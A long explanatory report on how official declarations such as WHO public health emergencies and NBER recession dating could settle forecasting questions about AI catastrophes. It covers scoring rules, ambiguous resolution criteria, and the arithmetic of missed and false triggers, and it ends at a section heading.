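# Official declarations in health, economics, disaster relief and accident investigation as precedents for resolving AI catastrophe questions

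## What a forecasting question gains from an official declaration

People on a forecasting platform assign probabilities to future events and later receive scores for accuracy. Each event is a question with written rules, and someone eventually has to compare those rules with what happened and record an answer. This takes a few minutes for an election or a monthly unemployment figure. For a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), it could take years of argument, because people may agree that something terrible happened but disagree about whether it counts as an AI catastrophe.

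The World Health Organization (WHO) declares international health emergencies. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research body, dates recessions. The US President declares major disasters, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, states the probable cause of accidents. Each of these is an official designation, a public, dated act by which an authorised body places an event in a defined class. A question writer who ties a question to such an act no longer has to define the event from scratch, but takes on a new risk that the body may designate an event that did not happen or fail to designate one that did.

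### From opening date to score

On Metaculus, one of the best-known forecasting platforms, forecasting on a question starts on its open date and stops on its close date. The outcome should be clear by a third date, the resolution date, though that is often only a guess. The question's author writes the resolution criteria, which define what counts as Yes and what counts as No, and often names a resolution source, the document or body whose statement decides the result. Only the platform's administrators can enter the result. They compare the criteria to a legal contract because if two careful readers understand the question differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own.

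Sometimes the administrators enter neither Yes nor No. They mark a question Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the rules don't cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case, so both are called annulment here. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8% of questions, and estimates a rate of about 4% for questions written by the paper's own AI system. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on three annulments in a sample of 100 that a human forecaster checked. In all three, the data source had no data available, once because a US government shutdown had halted official data collection.

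The scoring is simple enough to do by hand. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For the Baseline score the platform rescales it so that a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100, which works out as

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability on the actual outcome. A forecaster at 80% gets +68 if the question resolves Yes and −132 if it resolves No. Someone who sincerely believes 80% therefore expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28, and would expect only about +21 after exaggerating to 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honesty pays best in this way. The Brier score, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is another proper rule in common use.

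With this scoring rule, the forecaster at 80% ends up 200 points worse off if an administrator enters No when Yes was right. The rule also means that forecasters do best by predicting *how the question will resolve*, which may differ from what will happen in the world.

A question can be very easy to resolve when its source is an official declaration. Metaculus' *Will the WHO declare a global health emergency (PHEIC) in 2024?* (2024) drew 487 forecasters. A PHEIC, or public health emergency of international concern, is the WHO's formal alarm. The page shows a community forecast of 10%, the question resolved Yes, and the community's Baseline score was −89.8. Although the forecast was poor, the question was easy to resolve because the WHO either made the declaration that year or did not. Good Judgment Open's *Will the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a new Public Health Emergency* (2024)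 had a deadline of July 1, 2025, but closed on August 14, 2024, the day the WHO declared an emergency over mpox.

### Why "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2030?" cannot be settled as it stands

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a proposed question with a ten-year horizon, had a link to a CNN story in place of resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test, credited to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively that the criteria had or had not been met. One of their examples of a question that has trouble passing is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. "Catastrophe by 2030" has the same trouble, because people could dispute what counts as a catastrophe, starting with the scale of the harm.

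In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Another Metaculus series defines a catastrophe as the loss of at least 10% of the human population within five years, or about 800 million people today. In June 2026 forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe of that size occurred. Each of these thresholds is reasonable, but the highest death toll is about eight million times the lowest.

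Financial losses are harder to count than deaths. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, and a reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasting questions on the subject, wondered whether the loss qualified. Most of the questions had rules that excluded it. A question about a massive AI catastrophe before 2030 did not, although its author presumably had something more direct in mind than a fall in share prices.

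People would argue about the cause as well. The two malfunction questions exclude disasters that a human ordered or that came from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that deliberate misuse of AI is enough for the massive-catastrophe question, so the same attack could resolve one question Yes and another No. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has a stricter rule for diffuse harm, such as the effect of a recommendation algorithm on mental health, which counts only if an investigation clearly ties a specific death toll to the system. Yet a clarification added in December 2025 lets in the accumulated deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers, which few people would call a catastrophe.

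"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and an event has several dates. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed how outcomes become final on Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts on real events. He distinguishes the moment when public evidence suffices, the moment when the rules permit an answer, and the later steps that make the answer final and transfer the money. The market's records show the later steps but provide no general measure of the first two moments. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), another study of Polymarket, avoids this problem by dating each event from the first web report that satisfies the market's rule. People could still dispute the date if an AI system starts to misbehave in one year and its damage crosses the threshold in the next.

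Most forecasting questions are resolved without dispute. Nechepurenko counts 1,604 disputes on Polymarket against 159,447 proposed outcomes, about 1%. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, looked for the cause of disputes by giving four language models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model told them apart 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The three researchers infer that disputes come less from the wording than from changing facts, conflicting reports and delays in authoritative confirmation. The experiment doesn't establish this, since a model may simply be bad at spotting weak wording. Their own main example is a dispute over wording, in which more than $200 million of trading depended on whether the jacket that President Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit was part of a "suit". Still, an official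 body can help with delays in authoritative confirmation.

### What the four kinds of act establish

The four bodies answer different questions, and a writer who borrows the wrong one gets a clean resolution of something nobody wanted to know.

A WHO declaration establishes that an emergency is under way. The Director-General makes it when an extraordinary event threatens to spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response, so it serves as an alarm, raised on incomplete evidence and without a death count. WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on January 30, 2020, but most countries did not respond urgently until later (Fortune, 2025).

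A committee of economists dates a recession in retrospect by naming the months in which economic activity peaked and bottomed out. This gives the recession a start and an end, and the committee does not have to say what caused it.

A major disaster declaration establishes that an event qualifies a state for federal aid. The decision depends partly on need and politics, and the same storm on a foreign coast would get no declaration. In an accident investigation, everyone already knows that the aircraft crashed, and the Board establishes why.

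Resolving a typical AI catastrophe question requires a toll, a date and a cause, and none of these official declarations supplies all three. A body modelled on the WHO could tell forecasters early that an AI system was out of control, but only one closer to the Safety Board could tell them afterwards that the system, rather than its operator, was to blame.

### Seven tests for a source

1. The body applies stated criteria. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. Its example of a poor question is whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials under pressure reach for vague language, and the forecasters are left to argue over it.

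2. A named person or committee has a duty to decide. When the mpox emergency that began in 2022 came to an end, an expert committee gave its advice and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, in the account of CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency*, replied: "I have accepted that advice." It was plain whose decision it was. Where a body may simply decline to consider a case, its silence resolves the question No by default.

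3. The decision is a public act with a date. A Metaculus question on when the next PHEIC would come resolved as July 23, 2022, and nothing more was necessary. In *CruxBench* (2026), by contrast, half of a sample of 50 unresolvable questions failed because the data were unstable, inaccessible or too coarse. One concerned daily revenue that appeared on a live dashboard and that no news source archived.

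4. The act comes soon enough. A further 18% of the *CruxBench* sample failed because the event or data release fell outside the resolution window.

5. The decider is independent of the people with a stake in the answer. On Polymarket, disputes can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) raises the worry that large holders can sway the result. For an AI body the worry would be about developers, and about governments that have bet on them.

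6. The decision is final, or the author specifies which version counts. Metaculus does sometimes re-resolve a question, and some authors provide for it in advance, as when an early election call turns out to be wrong.

7. The body has the power to attribute cause. Without this, the argument over human orders, negligence and misuse lands back with the platform's administrators, who have no investigators. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

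Some of these tests conflict, because finding a cause takes time and a fast decision is more likely to need revision. A source can also pass most of the tests and still not fit the question. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* points out that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both official winners of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, but the Polymarket contract allowed only one winner.

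### Working back from the designation to the event

Metaculus tells its reviewers to ask whether a question is about the source or about the true answer, and assumes the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise. Once an author does tie a question to a designation, the forecast is a forecast of the designation. Call the designation D and the event that the author had in mind E. The body can go wrong in two ways. In a missed trigger, the event happens and the body does not designate it before the question closes. In a false trigger, the body makes the designation although the event did not happen. Let s be the chance of a designation in time if the event happens, and f the chance of a false trigger if it does not. Then

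P(D) = P(E)s + (1 − P(E))f

Suppose the event has a 10% chance, s is 60% and f is 2%. The probability that the event occurs and is designated in time is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. False triggers add 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. A well-informed forecaster should therefore enter 7.8%, and anyone who reads that figure as the chance of a catastrophe will underestimate the risk by about a fifth.

To get the event back, solve for P(E):

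P(E) = (P(D) − f) / (s − f)

With the same numbers, this is 0.058 / 0.58, or 10%. The inversion works only if s is larger than f, since a body that is as likely to act without the event as with it gives no information. The result also changes a lot with the assumptions. All the rows below start from the same 7.8% forecast.

| s | f | Implied P(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 2% | 10.0% |
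| 30% | 2% | 20.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 13.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 5.1% |

The value of s depends largely on timing. For example, a question might cover three years, and a body might always designate the event but need exactly twelve months to do it. If the event is equally likely at any time in those three years, a third of the possible dates leave too little time for a designation before the question closes, so s cannot exceed 67%.

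False triggers matter most when the event is rare. In the worked example, they account for 1.8 of the 7.8 points, or 23%. If P(E) is lowered to 1% and s and f stay the same, P(D) is about 2.6%, and false triggers account for 77% of it. A Yes would then more likely than not mean that the event the question's author cared about had not happened. The obvious source for values of s and f is the declaring body's past conduct: which events it designated, how quickly, and which it passed over.

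## The World Health Organization's public health emergency declarations

WHO has declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) nine times since 2009. During one Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it waited 350 days before declaring one, and during a later outbreak in the same region it waited two. Anyone who ties a forecasting question to a PHEIC declaration should understand why the delay can vary so much.

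WHO declares these emergencies under the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states. WHO's member states rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and created the category of public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). They amended the regulations again in 2024, and WHO lists the amended text as current since September 19, 2025.

### From an outbreak to a declaration

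An event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) only if WHO's Director-General has determined that it is one. The definition also requires that the event be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries and possibly need a coordinated response. Because there can be no undeclared PHEIC, a question that asks only whether there will be a PHEIC cannot have a missed or false trigger. Those errors occur when the question's writer uses the PHEIC to stand for something else, such as a deadly pandemic.

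The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, cases or countries. It covers illness of any origin, so an outbreak of a pathogen designed with the help of AI could qualify. The declaration would not establish who made the pathogen or how. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals without spreading illness would probably fall outside the definition.

Officials in the state where an event occurs first consider four questions: whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two, they must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO may also use reports from other sources, but it must first ask the state to verify them. Unless the state agrees, WHO may not make its report generally available, even to other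 governments, until WHO declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that one of a few other conditions holds. Forecasters may therefore have less information than the person who decides whether to declare an emergency.

The Director-General then consults the affected state. Under Article 12 of the Regulations, if the two agree that there is a PHEIC, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, for its views on what countries should do. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must ask the committee whether there is a PHEIC. The Director-General picks the committee's members, normally including at least one expert nominated by the affected state, and makes the final decision in both cases. In doing so, the Director-General weighs the committee's advice along with the state's information, the scientific evidence and an assessment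 of the risk.

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues non-binding temporary recommendations. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces this rule with the 2024 changes marked. The PHEIC itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General, after consulting the affected state and the committee, decides that the event no longer meets the definition.

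### "Pandemic" and "pandemic emergency"

On March 11, 2020, when WHO had counted about 118,000 COVID-19 cases in 114 countries, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told reporters that the disease could be characterised as a pandemic. The Regulations had no pandemic category at the time, although many people remember his remark as the official declaration. Tedros had declared the PHEIC six weeks earlier, and the March remark added no powers or duties. If a question written in early 2020 had asked whether WHO would "declare a pandemic" by March 15, its resolver would have had to decide whether a comment at a press briefing was a declaration.

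The 2024 amendments added a formal level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency. It applies only to a communicable disease that has spread widely in several states, exceeds the capacity of their health systems, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. A high risk is enough for each of the first three conditions, so WHO could declare a pandemic emergency before there is a pandemic.

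Under the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, when the Director-General determines that there is a public health emergency of international concern, he must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. This gives question writers an explicit yes or no. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments, seven of them because they need parliamentary approval first. The Director-General can still declare a pandemic emergency, but some governments may not recognise it.

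### The nine emergencies

| Event | Declared | Ended | Committee's position at the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 25, 2009 | August 10, 2010 | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Polio | May 5, 2014 | Still in force | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 8, 2014 | March 29, 2016 | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika | February 1, 2016 | November 18, 2016 | In favour, at its first meeting |
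| Ebola, eastern DRC (Kivu) | July 17, 2019 | June 26, 2020 | In favour, at its fourth meeting |
| COVID-19 | January 30, 2020 | May 5, 2023 | In favour, at its second meeting |
| Mpox | July 23, 2022 | May 11, 2023 | Mostly against, at its second meeting |
| Mpox, clade I strain | August 14, 2024 | September 5, 2025 | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | May 17, 2026 | Still in force in November 2026 | Had not met |

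In 2016 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the emergency in the fourth row over clusters of microcephaly (abnormally small heads in newborns) and other neurological disorders, which scientists suspected the Zika virus of causing. The declaration was not over Zika infection itself, though news reports called it the Zika emergency. A careful reader of a question on whether WHO would "declare Zika a PHEIC" could therefore have argued for No.

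From 2009 to 2024, Directors-General put eleven events before an emergency committee, and eight of them became PHEICs. The other three were the respiratory disease MERS, a 2016 outbreak of yellow fever in Angola and the DRC, and a May 2018 outbreak of Ebola in the western DRC. Only five of the eleven became PHEICs at the committee's first meeting. So before 2026, news that a committee would meet strongly suggested an eventual declaration, but the chance of one that week was only about even.

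The record also reflects the judgement of just two people, since Chan made the first four declarations and Tedros the other five. Tedros's second term ends in August 2027, so a forecast that runs past that date has to allow for a successor who may decide differently.

### The disputed decisions

**Ebola in Kivu.** The government of the DRC declared this outbreak on August 1, 2018. The committee advised against a PHEIC in October 2018 and again in April 2019. It met for a third time on June 14, 2019, three days after Uganda confirmed its first cases from the outbreak. By then there had been more than 2,000 cases. According to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*, the committee still concluded that the outbreak was an emergency for the DRC and the region but did not meet all the criteria for a PHEIC.

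Preben Aavitsland, who chaired that meeting, told reporters that the committee saw nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Members feared that other countries would close their borders and halt trade with the DRC. That consideration is not part of the definition of a PHEIC, so a forecaster who had compared the outbreak with the definition would probably have wrongly expected a declaration. The declaration came on July 17, after a case had appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. More than 1,600 people had died by then.

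When WHO's Emergency Committee on COVID-19 met on January 22 and 23, 2020, its members were about evenly divided on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare one. WHO knew of fewer than 600 confirmed cases at the time. By the committee's next meeting, on January 30, there were more than 7,700 confirmed cases in China and others in 18 other countries. The members agreed almost unanimously that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one that day. A question asking whether WHO would declare a PHEIC by January 29 would have resolved No, although the virus was already spreading in several countries.

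Some members had objected in January that a yes-or-no choice was too crude, and wanted an intermediate level of alert. In the negotiations that led to the 2024 amendments, governments considered an "early action alert" for events short of a PHEIC but rejected it. They added a level above the PHEIC instead.

**Mpox in 2022.** The committee advised against a PHEIC in June. It met again on July 21 and was still split, with nine members against and six in favour. Two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway, the first time a Director-General had gone against the majority of the committee. Countries had reported about 16,000 cases and only five deaths, but he gave more weight to how quickly the virus was spreading, in ways that experts did not yet understand well.

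**MERS.** The MERS committee met ten times between July 2013 and September 2015 without advising a PHEIC. In 2015 a single infected traveller set off an outbreak in South Korea with 186 cases and 38 deaths. The committee met during the outbreak and again decided that it did not qualify, mainly because the virus, which people mostly catch from camels or in hospitals, was not spreading steadily in the wider community. A question writer interested in deadly new viruses that cross borders would call this a missed trigger. One interested in pandemics would not, because the committee was right that MERS would not become one.

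**Polio.** Chan declared this PHEIC in May 2014, when countries were exporting the virus during its usual low season. It is still in force, although wild poliovirus paralysed only about 100 people in 2024. The temporary recommendations should have ended with the Assembly of May 2015, the second after the declaration, but WHO keeps renewing them. Because of polio, at least one PHEIC has been in force every day since May 2014, so question writers need to ask whether WHO will declare a *new* one.

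These cases make it hard to put a single value on s, the chance that a body designates an event in time if the event happens. The three Ebola emergencies are the best comparison, because the disease is nearly the same. Guinea notified WHO of the West African outbreak in March 2014, about 138 days before the declaration. The delay was 350 days for the Kivu outbreak, declared an emergency in 2019, and two days for the 2026 outbreak. Suppose a question covers one year, an outbreak is equally likely to begin on any day of that year, and WHO always declares in the end. Then s would be 62% with the 2014 delay, 4% with the 2019 delay and more than 99% with the 2026 delay. With only three outbreaks and such different delays, an average would not be of much use.

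### The Ebola declaration of 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola disease on May 15, 2026. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most earlier epidemics, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment. Two days later, in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus determined that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern but did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. As of May 16, Ituri province in the eastern DRC had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had two more confirmed cases in Kampala, both in people who had travelled from the DRC and had no apparent link to each other.

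WHO had eight confirmed cases, far fewer than the 2,000 of June 2019. It acted mainly because the outbreak was potentially much larger than the one health workers were detecting. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, there were clusters of unexplained deaths across the province, and at least four health workers had died. WHO corrected its statement within the day but left the declaration in place. The first version listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital of the DRC, but a second test came back negative, so WHO replaced the sentence and added an editor's note. A question on whether Ebola had reached Kinshasa could easily have been wrongly resolved Yes that morning on WHO's own authority.

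Tedros declared the emergency before the committee had met. He wrote in the declaration that he would convene it as soon as possible, and it first met on May 19. Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* that no Director-General had ever declared a PHEIC before convening the committee. The committee agreed with Tedros on both points, and he issued temporary recommendations on May 22 (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, said, "Our prime aim was to support the decision", which suggests that little was left to decide.

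The rules appear to allow this. The declaration cites the second paragraph of Article 12, under which the Director-General first agrees with the affected state that there is a PHEIC and only then asks the committee about recommendations. Both governments had been consulted. However, another paragraph of the same article suggests that the committee should be heard first, because it lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider when deciding whether there is a PHEIC. The order of steps in the second paragraph was not new in 2024. In the European Commission's marked-up text, the only change to that paragraph is that it refers to where an event "is occurring" instead of where it "arises". Directors-General had apparently had this option since 2005 and had not used it.

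This gives forecasters a reason to watch the Director-General more closely than the committee. Tedros followed the committee's advice on Kivu, overrode most of its members on mpox in 2022, and made the 2026 declaration before it had advised him. A question that required "the Emergency Committee advises WHO to declare a PHEIC" would have resolved differently from a question about the declaration itself in 2022, and two days after it in 2026.

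The committee met again on August 18. By then Uganda had found no new cases for a month, but the epidemic was still growing quickly in the DRC, which the committee viewed with "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Tedros kept the PHEIC and again found no pandemic emergency. The event's name had also changed, from one covering the DRC and Uganda in the May declaration to one covering only the DRC in the August report. A question about an emergency "in Uganda" would have needed a rule for this change.

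At the third meeting, on November 17, 2026, Tedros said in his opening remarks that there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces (WHO, 2026). The epidemic was by then the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. The next day he announced that the PHEIC would stay in force, as Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reported. WHO issued new recommendations on November 25, and neither Axadle nor RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026) mentions any move to a pandemic emergency. WHO was therefore right to raise the alarm in May, when the DRC had eight confirmed cases, six months before the count passed 11,000. It has not declared a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert, even after more than 5,000 deaths.

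The dates also show why a writer should not use temporary recommendations to judge whether the emergency is in force. The May 22 set would have lapsed on August 22, two days before WHO issued the next set. That set would have lapsed on November 24, a day before its replacement. Unless WHO extended them, the emergency twice continued for a day or two without any temporary recommendations. The recommendations also have a final limit in May 2027, because the 2026 Assembly opened the day after the declaration and counts as the first of the two that the rule allows.

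### How the Metaculus questions resolved

Metaculus has used these declarations to settle several questions. *When will the WHO COVID-19 PHEIC expire?* (2023) opened on March 31, 2023, and resolved as May 5, 2023, the day Tedros announced the end of the emergency. Its 18 forecasters had a median date of June 6 and gave an 8% chance that the emergency would last beyond the end of the year. Their Baseline score of −0.3 was about what they would have earned by spreading their probability evenly over the whole range of dates.

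The verb in that title is wrong, since only a PHEIC's temporary recommendations expire, after three months. WHO had last issued a set for COVID-19 on January 30, 2023, so a reader could have argued that the right answer was April 30. Another candidate was May 4, when the committee met. The question still resolved easily because one person publicly ended the emergency on one day, and almost any reader would have recognised that as the event in question.

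The end of the pandemic is harder to resolve than the end of the emergency. Metaculus also has an open question on the date when WHO announces the end of the COVID-19 *pandemic*, which 31 forecasters estimated as March 22, 2028. No formal act marked the start of the pandemic, and the Regulations provide none for ending it. The emergency question took five weeks to resolve, but this one may stay open for years because WHO has no particular reason to make such an announcement.

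*New PHEIC in 2024?* was the condition for a pair of Metaculus questions on whether there would be an international pandemic treaty before 2025. Twenty forecasters put the chance at 3% if there was a new PHEIC and 1% if there was not. WHO declared the mpox emergency in August 2024, so Metaculus annulled the forecasts that assumed no new PHEIC and scored only the others. The remaining question resolved No because countries did not adopt the Pandemic Agreement until 2025. The PHEIC worked well here because a conditional question needs a condition that somebody can settle clearly.

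The separate question on a PHEIC in 2024 had a community forecast of 10% and resolved Yes on the same declaration. WHO had declared at least one new PHEIC in six of the 17 calendar years (35%) from 2007, when the Regulations took effect, to 2023. That sample is too small to show that 10% was unreasonable, but it suggests that forecasters were picturing something rarer than what the question asked about.

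*Before 2032, will the US declare a new public health emergency* covered emergencies "due to an infectious disease outbreak or bioterrorist attack". It had 39 forecasters and a community forecast of 79%, and resolved Yes. A US public health emergency is separate from a PHEIC. The Secretary of Health and Human Services declares it under US law, and it lasts 90 days unless renewed. Secretaries have also declared emergencies for hurricanes and the opioid crisis, so the question had to be limited to infectious disease and bioterrorism. It most likely resolved Yes because of the mpox emergency declared on August 4, 2022, during an outbreak that killed a few dozen people in the United States.

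Of these questions, the American one may well have resolved Yes on a smaller event than its writer meant. It looked a decade ahead and listed outbreaks alongside bioterrorism, so the writer probably had something worse in mind than mpox in 2022, although the wording plainly covered it. The COVID-19 question avoided this problem because it concerned one known emergency. The mismatch was milder in the question on 2024, whose writer asked about a PHEIC and got one, after a year in which the DRC had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths. Anyone who read the 10% as the chance of another COVID-19 would have misunderstood it.

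Of the nine PHEICs, only COVID-19 killed more than a million people. If a question writer had used a PHEIC as the sign of a pandemic that large, the other eight would have been false triggers, even though WHO made no mistake in declaring them. Forecasters seem to understand the difference. On open Metaculus questions, they gave a 51% chance that WHO would declare a PHEIC over bird flu before 2030, and a 29% chance of a pandemic of H5N1, the main bird flu strain, by the same date. If any such pandemic would also lead to a PHEIC, these forecasts imply at least a 22% chance of a PHEIC without an H5N1 pandemic. The gap is only approximate, because the two questions had different forecasters and may have used different definitions. Question writers can avoid the problem by adding a death toll to the criteria or by asking about a pandemic emergency, though nobody yet knows how readily WHO will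 declare one.

### What US withdrawal and funding cuts change

The sources disagree on whether the United States has left WHO. Anderson wrote in May 2026 that it had withdrawn and stopped funding the organization. According to an allAfrica report from the same week, the World Health Assembly was expected to discuss the implications of a US notification of intent to withdraw. The US government considers its withdrawal complete as of January 2026. A question on whether the country "is a member of WHO" would therefore need to specify whose records count.

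WHO can declare a PHEIC without American membership. The Director-General declared one in May 2026 and kept it in force in August and November, and no government had a veto. A question on a new PHEIC can still use WHO as its resolution source with the same wording.

The larger effect is probably on speed. WHO had nearly $360 million in unpaid contributions at the end of 2025 and has cut staff, allAfrica reported. With fewer people looking for outbreaks, WHO could learn of them later, which would lower s for any question with a deadline. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. WHO officials thought that the Ebola outbreak had begun a couple of months before anyone identified it, and Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called WHO "a little late". Reporters repeatedly asked Tedros whether American cuts to disease surveillance in the DRC were to blame. He declined to say so, and pointed to the war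 in Ituri and to standard tests that could not detect this strain. WHO declared the emergency two days after the virus was identified, so nearly all the delay was in detection.

If an outbreak starts in the United States, a WHO declaration might come late or rest on weaker evidence. The Director-General relies mainly on information from the affected state, and it is unclear whether a country that leaves WHO must still notify it of outbreaks. WHO could use press reports and other countries' data, but it would still have to ask the US government to verify them. For events that begin in the United States, a question writer could name the US health secretary's determination as a second source and say which of the two takes precedence if they differ.

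American policy has also moved away from WHO's advice. WHO recommended in May 2026 that no country close its borders over Ebola, but the United States banned the entry of citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan. A PHEIC was never a good guide to what governments would do, and it is now a worse guide to what the United States will do. A question about American travel bans, emergency spending or vaccine orders should refer directly to the American decision.

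## The dating of American recessions by the National Bureau of Economic Research

The economists who date American recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research wait until they are sure, whereas WHO declares an emergency while an outbreak is still spreading. Twice since 1980, the economists have announced the start of a recession that had already ended. They have never changed a date after announcing it, but a question writer who relies on them may wait a year for an answer. Many platforms prefer quicker rules that anyone can apply to published statistics. By those rules, the United States had a recession in 2022 that the economists never recognised.

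### How the committee chooses a date

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a non-profit organisation, dates American recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee dates each recession from the month when activity peaks to the next low point, or trough.

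The committee therefore considers depth, diffusion and duration. A downturn has to meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, short of the "more than a few months" in the committee's definition, but the committee counted it because activity had fallen so far and in so many industries. Anyone who had treated duration as a fixed minimum would have forecast that decision wrongly.

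Most of the evidence comes from six monthly statistics:

- personal income, adjusted for inflation and excluding government transfers
- jobs on employers' payrolls
- employment as households report it
- consumer spending, adjusted for inflation
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for inflation
- industrial production

According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee has no fixed formula, but in recent decades it has given most weight to income and payroll jobs. It also names the calendar quarter of each peak and trough, giving equal weight to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and gross domestic income (GDI), what people and firms earn from producing it. The two are equal in theory, but the estimates often differ.

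The six series do not all turn in the same month. In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for its first 46 years, called this the basic problem of dating a business cycle. He gave the example of 1990, when real income peaked in July, the month the committee chose, but other indicators turned in other months. The committee later placed a trough in June 2009, eight months before payroll jobs stopped falling. In 2020 it used weekly claims for unemployment insurance, to which it normally gives little weight, because the monthly job surveys had missed the layoffs of late March. A forecaster who follows all of these figures may therefore be unable to calculate the committee's decision.

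The committee announces a peak only when it is confident enough that a recession has occurred that, even if the economy began to grow the next day, it would call that growth a new expansion. It also allows time for the statistical agencies to revise their figures. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel wrote that the committee's priority "is not to be the fastest, but to be definitive." The committee has not changed any dates since NBER created it in 1978, though NBER had revised some before then.

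### Authority without a statute

No law gives NBER the job of dating recessions. It published its first business cycle dates in 1929. In 1961 the US Department of Commerce began printing NBER's dates in a new monthly publication on business cycles, without endorsing them. Later government publications did the same, and no federal agency has produced a rival list. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* calls NBER's dating committee the "generally recognized arbiter" of when recessions begin and end. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, calls NBER the "near-official arbiter".

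NBER's authority comes from habit. Its economists Mitchell and Burns, whose books became the standard works on business cycles, had done the research before the government needed a list of recessions, and nobody else wanted the work. A private body that judged AI incidents could gain similar standing without a statute, but it might take decades. NBER had been publishing its dates for about thirty years before the Commerce Department reprinted them.

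NBER's president appoints the committee's members after consulting its chair and NBER's board. No government official has to approve a date, so the committee is more independent than most possible resolution sources. But it works mainly from federal statistics. A user of Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, chose NBER to resolve a question partly because the government could not sway it as easily by faking data (Manifold's *Will the NBER Announce the US is in recession during 2025*). The committee's judgement may offer some protection if one figure is distorted, but not if most of them are.

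The committee has no deadline for its announcements and no duty to announce that a recession has *not* happened. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* lists 12 peaks and troughs and seven interim memos since 1979, and nothing for 2022. A question about whether the committee will declare a recession therefore resolves No when the committee has announced nothing, not when it rules a recession out.

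### The cost of a December deadline

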